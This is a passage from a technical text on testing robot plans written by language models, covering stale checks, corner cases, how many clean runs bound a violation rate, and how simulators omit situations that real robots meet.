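In all three plans, the robot spends time waiting between the check and the action, and the world changes in the meantime. The code still looks right because in most programs a variable keeps its value until some line changes it, so a reader can check an `if` once and move on. In a robot plan, a person can walk off with the backpack without any line of code recording it. A similar fault in file handling is called "time of check to time of use", in which a program checks that a user may write to a file, and somebody swaps the file before the program opens it.

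To look for stale checks, a reader can start at each action that the rule restricts and trace every path back through the code to the latest observation of each condition in the rule, noting any step that takes time. In `bring_backpack_1`, tracing back from the second question leads through the loop and past the first question before reaching the check for the backpack.

Checking again shortens the gap between observation and action but cannot close it. A pedestrian can still step out just after `pedestrian_observed` has returned False. The pedestrian rule allows for this because it uses the X operator to compare the velocity with what was in view one step earlier. The backpack rule has no X, so the backpack must be in the room during the same step in which the robot asks. If every call is a separate step, even `bring_backpack_2` can break this rule, since somebody could take the backpack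 between the check and the question. Yang and colleagues report that the plan satisfies the rule, which is correct if the two checks and the question count as one step. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* defines steps this way, pairing the state of the surroundings with the action the controller takes in response.

A stale check can also arise from joining two plans that are each correct. Suppose we cut the faulty driving plan in two just before its last line. The first half observes and perhaps stops, but never publishes a velocity, and the second half only publishes a velocity. If a trace starts with the plan's first call, each half satisfies the pedestrian rule by itself, but the two in sequence do not. Yang and colleagues prove that compliant plans stay compliant in sequence, but they assume that no join between them completes a bad prefix, and this join completes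 one.

Another remedy is a guard outside the plan that checks each action against the rules just before the robot performs it. Li and colleagues describe one called the Safety Chip, which encodes constraints in temporal logic and removes proposed actions that would violate them. A guard like this could have blocked the last line of the faulty driving plan while the second pedestrian was crossing, but the plan would then have ended without the turn.

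### Other kinds of corner case

Some corner cases have nothing to do with old information. Consider a plan that uses a distance sensor:

```python
if distance_ahead() < 1.0:
    stop()
else:
    velocity_publisher()
```

Some sensors return the special value "not a number" when a measurement fails. In Python, comparing that value with 1.0 gives False, so the robot drives on. The observation is fresh, but the code's author did not expect its value.

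Other failures need a rare combination of conditions, each of them ordinary:

```python
if obstacle_left():
    steer_right()
elif obstacle_right():
    steer_left()
```

The robot avoids a single obstacle on its left or right, but when there is one on each side, it steers right, into the obstacle there. If each side has an obstacle in 5% of situations, independently of the other, both sides do in 0.25%. A tester who tries the left and right separately will see the robot pass both tests.

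In a timing failure, events happen in the usual order, but one takes an unusually long or short time. Suppose `ask` times out after 30 seconds and the plan treats silence as a refusal. Someone who agrees after 31 seconds may be lowering the backpack into the basket as the robot drives away. Looking for the backpack again would not prevent this, since it is still in the room.

Finally, some violations occur only after a long series of actions. A robot that estimates its heading by adding up its own movements may have an error of half a degree per turn. This is harmless after one turn, but if the errors over 20 turns are all in the same direction, the robot is 10 degrees off and may be heading for the kerb. Tests that each cover a single turn would not reveal this, however many are run.

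These kinds of corner case overlap, and a stale check always involves timing to some degree. Distinguishing them still helps a tester because each kind calls for different tests. Unusual values and combinations can be present from the start of a run, but a long history takes a long run to build up. A test can expose a stale check only if something changes between the check and the action that relies on it.

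### Why a hundred runs can miss the second pedestrian

Suppose, for illustration, that a pedestrian is in view in 10% of test runs of `turn_right_90_degrees_1`, and that in 2% of those runs a second pedestrian is there when the stop ends. The plan then breaks the rule in 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2% of its runs.

If the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all miss the violation is 0.998^n. This is 96% for 20 runs and 82% for 100 runs. The tester needs about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the violation at least once, because 0.998^n must be no more than 0.05. The next section covers the inverse problem of what a clean record implies about an unknown violation rate.

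A robot that makes 50 turns a day in conditions like those of the test will make 1,500 in a month, which gives it a 95% chance of breaking the rule at least once in that time.

Measuring how much of the code the tests have executed would not warn the tester either. In 100 runs, the robot meets a first pedestrian about ten times, so the tests execute every line of the plan and take the `if` both ways. The probability that none of those ten encounters includes a second pedestrian is 0.98^10, again about 82%. The corner case depends on a particular change in the world while one of the lines runs, which this measurement does not record.

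The 2% depends on how busy the street is as well as on the plan. If pedestrians arrive at random, one every five minutes on average, and the robot stands still for six seconds, a second pedestrian arrives during about 2% of stops. With one every 30 seconds, the figure is about 18%. If a first pedestrian is in view in 60% of runs on this busier street, the plan breaks the rule in about 11% of runs. The same faulty line is then no longer a corner case, because 20 runs have a 90% chance of exposing it.

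The tester can also raise the violation rate deliberately. If every run on the quiet street starts with a pedestrian in front of the robot, the rate rises from 0.2% to 2%, and about 150 runs give the same 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

### How strong the evidence is

Yang and colleagues argue that experiments would hardly catch the backpack case, but they did not measure this, which would have meant running the faulty plan many times, with people coming and going, and counting the violations. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* claims that human inspection would hardly catch the right-turn fault. This claim is also unmeasured, and it seems too strong for a plan of five short steps, because a reader who knows to look for stale checks could find the fault in a minute or two.

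The same paper contains some evidence that runs do expose violations. The researchers ran controllers from before and after fine-tuning in CARLA, a driving simulator, and measured the percentage of traces that satisfied each of five rules, including the one about right turns. The percentage was higher after fine-tuning for all five, so some of the earlier traces must have broken the right-turn rule. But the percentages combine traces from several controllers, so they do not show whether any of those traces contained the red-light case or how many runs it would take to find it.

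Plans that could break a rule were fairly common in the 2024 work, though a given plan might break it only rarely. Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 100 compliant driving plans raised the probability of satisfying a rule by over 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent. The starting probability was therefore at most about two thirds, whether the increase was relative or in percentage points. A single correct example in the prompt worked equally well. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 2 are far behind current models, so these figures are not an estimate of how often a coding agent would make the same mistake today.

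Once a tester knows the counterexample, they can reproduce it in one run. In a simulator, the tester puts a pedestrian in front of the robot and has a second one step out as the first leaves. The faulty driving plan breaks the rule every time, while the compliant one stops again. Yang and colleagues show the same failure on a real wheeled robot, which publishes a velocity while a pedestrian is in view. For the backpack, the tester needs two helpers, one to refuse and carry the backpack out, and another to walk in afterwards. Both tests are easy to keep and repeat on every new plan the generator writes for the task.

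## How many clean runs bound a violation rate

In the second-pedestrian example, we assumed a violation rate of 0.2% and calculated how many runs would expose it. In practice, the tester has a record of clean runs and wants to know how high the violation rate could still be.

### The bound for a clean record

Let p be the plan's violation rate in the situations from which the tester draws. If the runs are independent, the probability that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)^n. A higher p makes a clean record less likely, so the tester can rule out every p that would have given it a probability below 5%. The highest rate that remains solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

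p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent runs show no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This bound is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Testing time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 13.9% | 20 minutes |
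| 50 | 5.8% | 50 minutes |
| 299 | 1% | 5 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2 days |
| about 3 million | one in a million | 5.7 years |

If the true violation rate is above the bound, a record this clean had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The probability that this particular plan's rate is below the bound also depends on how likely the plan was to be good before testing, so it need not be 95%.

*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating learned control policies, distinguishes the reliability threshold, which is the highest failure probability the user will accept, from the confidence level, which limits the risk of being misled by a lucky sample. With a threshold of 5%, a tester needs 45 clean runs for 90% confidence, 59 for 95% and 90 for 99%. Raising confidence from 90% to 99% therefore doubles the number of runs, while lowering the threshold from 5% to 0.5% takes about ten times as many.

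If some runs violate the specification, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *CORE-RL* uses. This bound is the highest violation rate at which there is still at least a 5% chance of seeing as few violations as were observed. One violation in 50 runs raises the bound from 5.8% to 9.1%.

The expected number of violations depends on the number of uses as well as the rate. A plan that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 0.95 probability of passing 50 tests, but it will fail about 10 times in 10,000 uses. To be 95% confident of no more than one violation on average in N uses, a tester has to bound the rate at 1/N, which takes about 3N clean runs, or three times as many runs as the plan will have in service.

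### Trial counts in current robot research

Robot papers rarely report enough trials for a tight bound. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers that train robot hands and finds that only 70 state how many trials a reported success rate is based on. Among the 39 that give a number of real-robot trials per task or condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual range for robot manipulation in general at 10 to 60 trials. A perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 25.9% after 10 trials and 4.9% after 60.

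Abuelsamen reports that a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 trials on hardware and 200 in simulation for each combination of task, policy and condition. Abuelsamen recommends about 100 hardware trials per combination, enough to estimate any success rate to within ten percentage points, but notes that nobody has yet carried out the full protocol.

The systems described earlier fall in the same range. The RoboEval simulator ran each new program five times before deployment, and five clean runs are consistent with a violation rate as high as 45%. The ASPIRE agent's programs were tested on 50 held-out situations per task, so a perfect score would only bound the failure rate at 5.8%.

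Papers also use different formulas, though the results are similar for clean records. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports Wilson intervals, a standard approximation, and gives a success rate between 72% and 100% for ten successes in ten trials. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) first assumes that every success rate is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. For a clean record, this has the same effect as adding one more clean run, so it lowers the bound after 20 runs from 13.9% to 13.3%.

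What counts as a trial matters more. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, each of the ten trials generates and trains a new policy, so the interval applies to the method that produces policies, much as pass@1 applies to a generator.

### The infeasibility of very low rates

Software that controls an aircraft must fail far less often than once in a million runs. Two 1993 papers argued that testing cannot establish rates this low, and their reasoning follows directly from the bound.

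In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once every 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait 114 years on average for one failure. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is within the requirement, they would need about three times as long with no failures.

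They also considered whether repairing the software between tests could shorten the testing time. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because frequent faults show up first, leaving the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of execution.

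Littlewood and Strigini also give an easily remembered form of the limit. If an observer with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for t hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is 50%. The result is almost the same for separate runs. After 50 clean runs, an observer who initially considered every violation rate equally likely should put the chance that the next 50 will all be clean at about 50%.

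*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If their death rate is as high as the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. For injuries and crashes, which are much more common, the same demonstration would take only a few million failure-free miles.

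A delivery plan is easier to test enough times than a flight controller, which receives ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait in their example falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. A symbolic simulator without physics can skip the driving and waiting in a delivery. At a tenth of a second per run, the 3 million runs in the table would take three and a half days.

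In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They wrote that as the number of tests grows, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test set-up and the method of judging results can be trusted. For example, if the simulator never includes someone walking off with the backpack, a million simulated deliveries won't show how the plan handles it.

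### Adding evidence from outside the runs

The zero-failure bound uses only the runs. A tester who has other reasons to trust the plan can use fewer runs. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) calculated the effect of such prior confidence for the RAND example in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Suppose engineers are already 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, perhaps because they have verified a simple subsystem that can bring it to a safe stop. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human, they need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. If their prior confidence is only 10%, they need 476 million.

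The method is deliberately pessimistic. A statement like "90% confident" doesn't specify how the remaining 10% is spread over possible failure rates, so Zhao and colleagues choose the spread that leaves the engineers least confident after the tests. When there are no failures, that spread puts all of the 10% on a rate barely worse than the human one, because among cars worse than human drivers, one with that rate is the least likely to fail during the tests.

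The same calculation works for a robot plan. Suppose the tester is 90% confident that the plan never breaks the rule and wants to be 95% confident that its violation rate is at most 1%. The alternative that is hardest to rule out is a rate just above 1%. The odds in the plan's favour must rise from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, and each clean run multiplies them by 1/0.99, so the tester needs 75 clean runs instead of 299. A tester who starts with 10% confidence needs 512. One who starts with 95% confidence needs none, because the prior belief alone supports the claim.

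Littlewood and Strigini had already warned about this dependence. A fairly long history of good results from the same process could justify a strong prior belief. If a generator has written n plans for similar tasks and all of them comply, someone who started with no opinion should give the next plan a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of complying, which is 90% after eight plans. The tester has to know that the earlier plans comply, for example from an exhaustive check like the one of `drive_forward(5)`, because clean runs alone would leave the same doubt about each of them. The new task also has to resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineering has no accepted measure of such similarity.

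Reasoning about the code can reduce the number of runs more reliably. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines sampling with symbolic proof. Sampling alone takes about 3 billion clean runs to bound a failure probability at one in a billion. If a proof rules out failure on all inputs except a remainder with probability w, the total failure probability is w times the failure probability within the remainder, so the tester has to sample only there. If w is one in a thousand, about 3 million clean runs in the remainder give the same bound.

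The faulty right-turn plan is a small example of this. Its code shows that it can break the pedestrian rule only if somebody is in view at its first observation, which happens in 10% of runs on the quiet street. If 299 runs that all start with a pedestrian in view were clean, they would bound the violation rate among such runs at 1%, and therefore the overall rate at 0.1%. The same bound would take 2,995 clean runs if they were drawn at random. Importance sampling, discussed with the search methods below, corrects for more general changes to the distribution of runs.

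### Statistical model checking and sequential tests

Statistical model checking is the formal-methods version of testing by traces. The tester builds a probabilistic model of the robot's surroundings, including, for example, how often pedestrians arrive. A computer draws a sample of runs from this model, rather than covering every possible run as ordinary model checking does, and checks each trace against a temporal-logic formula. The tester then uses statistics to bound the probability of a violation or to decide whether it is below some limit.

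The main advantage of this bound is that the number of runs needed depends on the rate and the confidence level, not on the size of the model. With 299 clean runs, the bound is 1% whether the model has a thousand possible traces or 2^40. However, the guarantee is probabilistic and holds only for the probabilities in the model. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026) uses a related certificate in robot motion planning. Its planner simulates one fixed policy many times, with independent randomness in each run, and converts the number of failures into an upper bound on that policy's failure probability.

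In 2002 Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons proposed deciding such questions with Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s, which lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the tester wants to tell a violation rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, with about a 5% risk of error either way. A score starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, because a clean run is slightly less likely at the higher rate, and each violation multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, or 10. The tester chooses the higher rate if the score reaches 19 and the lower rate if it falls to 1/19.

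A plan without violations needs 326 runs to reach the lower limit, and one violation adds about 254 runs. A plan that breaks the rule in 10% of its runs normally reaches the upper limit at its second violation, after 20 runs on average. Stopping early therefore saves many runs on bad plans but almost none on plans that keep passing.

Snyder and colleagues developed a sequential test for comparing two robot policies. Its score rises when the new policy does better than the old one in a pair of trials and falls when it does worse. If the new policy is no better, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the experimenter checks it. On existing robot data, the test needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size comparisons, partly because it can use graded results such as the share of a task completed. The test helps a developer choose between policies, but it doesn't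 reduce the 299 clean runs needed to bound one plan's violation rate at 1%.

### Independence, a fixed distribution and a fixed plan

The bound depends on how the tester obtained the runs, and a clean record gives no warning if one of its assumptions is false.

Runs are not independent when a shared condition decides their outcomes. Suppose that on 5% of days the light in the lounge defeats the robot's person detector, and that the plan breaks its rule in every run on those days and in none on other days. Its long-run violation rate is 5%. If 50 runs each took place on a different, randomly chosen day, the probability that all were clean would be only 7.7%. Fifty runs on the same day in effect test the plan once, so the probability that all are clean is 95%. A tester who treated those 50 clean runs as independent would report a bound of 5.8%.

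Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. His method extends the pessimistic calculation used for cars to tests that may be correlated.

When a robot works through a series of jobs without a reset, the jobs are not independent, because each starts from whatever the last one left behind. Holiday Robotics' *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulator for factory robots, therefore treats a whole series of jobs as the unit of analysis. If a delivery robot makes 20 clean deliveries in each of 10 separate sessions, counting all 200 as independent gives a bound of 1.5%. Counting only the 10 sessions gives a bound of 25.9%, which holds however the deliveries within a session affect one another. Repeating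 a run from the same starting situation adds no evidence if the simulator and the plan are both deterministic.

The runs also have to come from the distribution the tester wants to make a claim about. Twenty situations an engineer picked by hand may be excellent tests, but they give no bound, because nobody knows how likely the engineer was to pick a failing one. A bound also holds only for the environment it was measured in. With the figures used earlier, the same faulty right-turn plan breaks its rule in 0.2% of runs on the quiet street and 11% on the busy one. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability measured in one environment into a prediction for another, and they gave the example of the same operating system having very different reliability at different sites.

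Finally, the plan has to stay the same. When a coding agent edits a program after a failure, the earlier clean runs belong to a different program. Most edits are improvements, but Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the software for a long time without failures. The count of clean runs restarts at zero unless someone can show from the code that the edit does not affect the earlier runs. If an agent writes new code during each trial, the whole system has to stay fixed, including the version of the language model.

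Even without edits, the tester must not restart the count after a violation. Suppose a plan breaks its rule in 20% of runs, and the tester keeps going until 20 clean runs in a row appear. Such a streak will eventually occur, after about 430 runs on average. Someone who sees only the last 20 runs will conclude that the violation rate is at most 13.9%.

### Choosing one plan from many

A generator can write a hundred plans in minutes, so a tester can easily test them all and keep one with a clean record. Suppose each of 100 candidates breaks the rule in 20% of its runs, and all runs are independent. The probability that a given candidate passes 20 tests is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, and the probability that at least one of the 100 does is 1 − (1 − 0.8^20)^100, or about 69%. The tester will probably find a plan with 20 clean runs and report a bound of 13.9%, although the plan's true violation rate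 is 20%.

The bound fails because it allows a 5% risk of a misleading record for each plan, and 100 plans give it 100 chances to happen. The Bonferroni correction divides that risk equally among the candidates, leaving 5%/100 = 0.05% for each. The bound for 20 clean runs is then 1 − 0.0005^(1/20), or 31.6%. This holds for whichever plan the tester chooses, even if the candidates share faults because the same model wrote them. Every surviving candidate would need 51 clean runs to bring the corrected bound back to 13.9%.

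It is simpler to run the chosen plan again. If it passes 20 runs that were not used to choose it, the ordinary bound of 13.9% applies. A plan with a 20% violation rate would have only a 1.2% chance of passing them all, regardless of how many plans it was chosen from. Developers of coding agents do much the same when they score a program on situations that the agent did not use to repair it.

However, fresh runs stop being an independent check once their results are used to choose a plan. This happens if the chosen plan fails and the tester moves on to the runner-up, and then to the next. It also happens slowly to a benchmark with a fixed set of held-out situations, because developers keep the changes that raise its score. Selection can also favour plans that exploit mistakes in the checker, and more runs with the same checker would not reveal those mistakes.

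### Filtering a generator's output

In the example of the 100 candidates, testing could not improve the choice because all the candidates were equally bad. Real generators produce plans of varying quality, so a plan with a clean record is more likely to be one of the better ones. How much testing helps depends on the kind of fault.

Suppose 10% of a generator's plans have a fault that breaks the rule in 1% of runs, and the other 90% never break it. The tester runs each plan 50 times and discards any with a violation. A faulty plan survives with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. Of 1,000 plans, all 900 good ones remain, along with about 61 of the 100 faulty ones. After 50,000 runs, the share of faulty plans has fallen only from 10% to 6.3%. Reducing it to 1% would take 239 runs per plan.

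Test runs catch frequent faults much more reliably than rare ones. Suppose that another 20% of the plans break the rule in a fifth of their runs, and the remaining 70% never break it. Requiring fifty clean runs removes almost all of the plans with the frequent fault, and the average violation rate drops about fiftyfold, from 4.1% to 0.08%. But about 8% of the surviving plans still have the rare fault, compared with 10% before testing.

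A long series of accepted plans without an incident may show that the filter works well against common mistakes. Any later incidents will mostly come from faults too rare for the filter to catch, so a few more runs of the same kind will not help much.

### When the bound is good enough

Whether 299 clean runs are enough depends on how much harm a violation does and how often the plan will run. If a delivery robot asks someone to load a backpack that is no longer there, it confuses the person and wastes a trip. At 50 deliveries a week, a violation rate of 1% means one such trip every two weeks, which an office may well accept. The 299 runs take an afternoon in a real-time simulator.

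Some robots also have requirements modest enough to check with a feasible amount of testing. For vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, Zhao and colleagues consider failure rates between one in 10,000 and one in 100. The zero-failure bound requires about 30,000 and 300 clean runs respectively. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine could reduce the overall risk because the human activity it replaces is known to fail quite often.

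In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini denied having suggested a numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which testing is useless, though people sometimes cite them for one. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing someone will pay for. Ashmore takes a similar view in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014). He argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case, and that a developer who skips it because no standard requires it may miss chances to reduce risk.

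The pedestrian rule is harder to test, but testing it is still feasible. A robot that makes 50 turns a day makes 18,250 a year. To be 95% confident that it averages no more than one violation a year, the tester needs about 55,000 clean runs. At one minute each, these take 38 days on one simulator or less than a day on 50. For a fleet of 1,000 robots limited to one violation a year in total, the tester would need 55 million.

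Turns made in service can count towards that total if the plan stays unchanged, somebody checks the traces, and the robots' first streets are typical of the ones they will use later. Ten robots would add about 15,000 turns a month, but people on the street would share the risk while the evidence builds up.

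## Situations that the test environment leaves out

The run counts so far apply only if the test environment can produce the violation. On the quiet street, about 1,500 runs would probably expose the faulty right-turn plan. But the violation requires a second pedestrian, so if the simulator never puts more than one in a run, no number of runs will expose the fault.

A situation is unsampled if the test environment can produce it but has not yet done so, and unreachable if the environment cannot produce it. More runs help only with unsampled situations. If every situation that would cause a violation is unreachable, the plan's violation rate in the test environment is zero, and the zero-failure bound approaches zero as clean runs accumulate. That bound is correct for the simulator but does not apply to the street. The traces look the same whether the missing situations are unsampled or unreachable,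 so the tester has to examine the environment.

### The backpack failure in RoboEval

RoboEval's world states set the objects and the pattern of each person's replies before the run starts. In the backpack failure, the world changes during the run, when one person carries the backpack away and another comes in. Hu and colleagues describe a simulator in which the robot's actions change the world, and they mention no event that moves an object or a person independently of the robot. If the simulator works as they describe, the backpack stays in the lounge until the robot picks it up.

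With one possible person and a yes/no reply, there are eight starting situations for `bring_backpack_1`, and they lead to four kinds of run.

| Backpack in lounge | Person in lounge | Reply | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes or no | either | goes back without asking |
| yes | no | either | waits until the time limit |
| yes | yes | "Yes" | asks once and goes back |
| yes | yes | "No" | asks repeatedly until the time limit |

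The robot asks only while the person and the backpack are both in the room, so all eight situations give traces without violations. Running them all would prove that the plan satisfies the backpack rule in this simulator, although it can break the rule in a real lounge. The last row comes closest to the failure because the robot asks again after a refusal, but the backpack is still there. The time limit would not reveal the fault either, because the compliant plan, `bring_backpack_2`, also keeps asking a person who always refuses.

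A later simulator, described in *Robo-Instruct* (Hu, Guha and colleagues, 2024), reaches many more situations because it builds the world while the program runs instead of starting from a list of objects. The first time a program calls `is_in_room("backpack")`, for example, the simulator picks True or False at random and stores the answer. It runs each program up to 100 times and rejects the program if any run contains an impossible action. The 5,000 programs collected this way mention about 1,000 locations and more than 900 objects, far more than anyone would want to write into world states by hand.

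But a stored answer changes only when one of the program's own calls changes it, so the backpack still cannot disappear on its own. A tester could adapt an existing feature of Robo-Instruct. After the robot picks up an apple, the simulator marks the presence of apples as undefined, since there may or may not be another. The tester could likewise mark the backpack's presence as undefined after every question and make its presence a precondition of `ask`. The precondition is necessary because `bring_backpack_1` never looks for the backpack again, so nothing else would trigger the simulator to determine whether it is still there.

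With these changes, the failure occurs when the backpack is there at first, a person is there, the person refuses, and the backpack has gone by the next question. If every random choice has even odds, this happens in at least 1 in 16 runs, so 100 runs have at least a 99.8% chance of exposing the fault. The changes make a previously unreachable situation easy to sample, but somebody had to think of the missing backpack first.

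*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) evaluates robot programs on RoboEval and also uses feedback from a simulated service robot as a training reward. If objects in that simulator stay where they are, a program gets no extra reward for checking their positions again before it acts. Omissions in a simulator can therefore affect which plans a generator learns to write, as well as which faults a tester finds.

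### Where omissions come from

Many of the situations that tests leave out are starting situations. A simulator usually sets the starting situation from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same start. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), which tests coding agents on ten simulated tasks, uses four evaluation seeds per task and excludes the seed on which the agent built its skill. This gives 40 results for each experimental condition, but only four starts per task. If all four runs of a task succeed, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 53%. Running each seed 25 times would give 100 runs per task, but from the same four starts.

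Repeated runs from the same start can be useful if the physics or the robot's software varies slightly from run to run, because they show how often that start leads to a different result. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated runs for this reason in *ReSkill* when two versions of a program had similar scores. Their reported totals count every repeat as an episode. For the general pickup task, they report 57 episodes on at most 45 layouts, so at least 12 episodes added no new layout.

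Sun and colleagues reset the scene before every trial on the real robot, which makes the trials easier to compare but also leaves out some situations. Nobody resets the scene for a robot in service, so a delivery robot may arrive in the lounge with yesterday's parcel still in its basket. Tests that always start with an empty basket can't show what happens when there is no room for the backpack.

In a simple simulator, an action normally works whenever it is possible. Hu and colleagues list six kinds of execution error in RoboEval, and all come from impossible requests, such as going to a room that does not exist or asking a question with nobody nearby, rather than from valid actions that fail. Robo-Instruct likewise assumes that `go_to` succeeds. A real robot may find the lounge door shut. `go_to` returns no value in either system, so unless the robot's software raises an error, the plan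 continues as if the robot had arrived. In `bring_backpack_1`, the robot would look for the backpack in the corridor, fail to find it and drive home without telling the user that the door was shut.

*Creating and Repairing Robot Programs in Open-World Domains* (2024) defines a run so that a robot call can fail or a person can interrupt. Either event produces an error message alongside the trace, and a language model uses both to write a program that continues from where the robot stopped.

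Delays are easy to leave out because simulated software can start and respond instantly. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that sends a robot to a table before its mapping and localisation software has finished starting. The command fails because the robot does not yet have a position estimate. Later in the same program, the robot has to drive to a point that was free when the language model wrote the code but may no longer be reachable. The paper's tool, VeBot, checks each part of the program against the latest map just before the robot executes it, and has the model rewrite an instruction if the target is unreachable. This protects that run, but it does not tell a tester in advance how often the problem will occur.

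A simulator that supplies the answers directly leaves out sensor errors. In RoboEval, `is_in_room` looks up an object in a list, so it never misses a backpack half hidden behind a sofa. Simulated people also always give an answer that fits the stored pattern, unlike real people.

Tests on a real robot in a laboratory also leave out some situations. If the experimenters keep other people out of the room during trials, the tests will not include someone taking the backpack away.

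### Measured differences between simulation and robot

Li and colleagues note in their survey that researchers rarely measure whether passing in simulation carries over to the robot. ReSkill has one of the clearer comparisons. For each of eight manipulation tasks, Sun and colleagues rebuilt the real scene in a simulator from one human demonstration, and a coding agent developed a program there. They then froze the program and ran it ten times in the rebuilt scene and ten times on the robot. The eight programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials (90%) and 62 of 80 real ones (77.5%).

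If all the trials are independent, the 95% interval for the difference of 12.5 percentage points runs from about 1 to 24 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain. It is clearer that a difference exists, because all eight tasks had fewer successes on the robot, by one or two trials each. If a task were equally likely to do better or worse there, the chance of all eight doing worse would be 1 in 256. We can learn very little from a single task, since 10 out of 10 and 9 out of 10 are compatible with the same success rate.

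Six of the tasks had no failures in 60 simulated runs, which puts an upper bound of 4.9% on their average failure rate in the simulator. On the robot, the same six programs failed in 8 of 60 trials, or 13%. The 95% lower bound on that rate is about 6.8%, so the simulated bound did not hold on the robot. Physics may not explain all of the difference, because the agent developed the programs in the same rebuilt scenes used to score them in simulation.

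The causes of the 18 failures on the robot match several of the omissions above. Six began with perception, when reflections or objects blocking one another made the robot miss or confuse objects. Eight happened during contact, for example when a brush stopped touching the block it was sweeping or a block slipped as one arm passed it to the other. In the remaining four, sensing errors made the program end a step too early or too late.

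In *Agentic RSR*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted whole tasks instead of trials. One agent reconstructed a simulated scene from a video of each of 18 workspaces, and a second agent developed a program for the task there. The second agent worked first with the objects' exact positions, then with only camera observations, and finally with random changes to object positions, the camera and the robot's movements. Ten tasks succeeded in simulation, and eight of those also succeeded on the robot. The paper reports this as 80% transfer, but with only ten tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%.

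This result also does not measure the reliability of a fixed plan. The program stays the same during a run, but an agent uses what the robot has just observed to decide when to continue, switch steps or retry, so a good agent can succeed where the program alone would have failed. The reconstructed scenes also depend on an agent's judgements about which objects can move, which the paper treats as hypotheses, not measurements. If the agent wrongly treats a vase as part of the table, no simulated run will show the robot knocking it over.

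With *ASPIRE*, the program itself changes between simulation and the real robot. Lu and colleagues explain that the real robot has its own perception, calibration and control software, so the coding agent must adapt its programs using feedback from real runs. The skills it learned in simulation often reduce the work this takes. But as with any other edit, clean runs from before the change don't count as tests of the new version.

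The most extreme difference comes from a test that used no simulator. In *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to insert a motorised endoscope into an opening without having recorded any insertions. They had recordings of two other skills, steering towards a target and moving forward through a model colon. A coding agent combined these skills in a simple controller that steers towards the opening and moves forward once the steering policy has predicted little bending four times in a row. The agent tested the controller by replay, running it on the recorded images. The results looked sensible, since the controller allowed forward motion more often when the endoscope was well aligned.

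On the physical endoscope, the controller completed none of 16 insertions, and a person had to make an emergency stop every time. The controller lunged forward, typically within 0.15 seconds, and had no way of reacting to contact. Replaying the recordings could not have shown this, because the next recorded image is the same whatever the controller does, and the recordings contained no images taken after such a lunge.

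Ng and colleagues also show that a good replay score can be misleading. They tested a predictor that ignored the images and repeated the previous recorded action. Its error was lower than that of their trained policies because consecutive recorded actions were so similar. The predictor could not have controlled the endoscope, because without a recording it would have had no correct previous action to copy.

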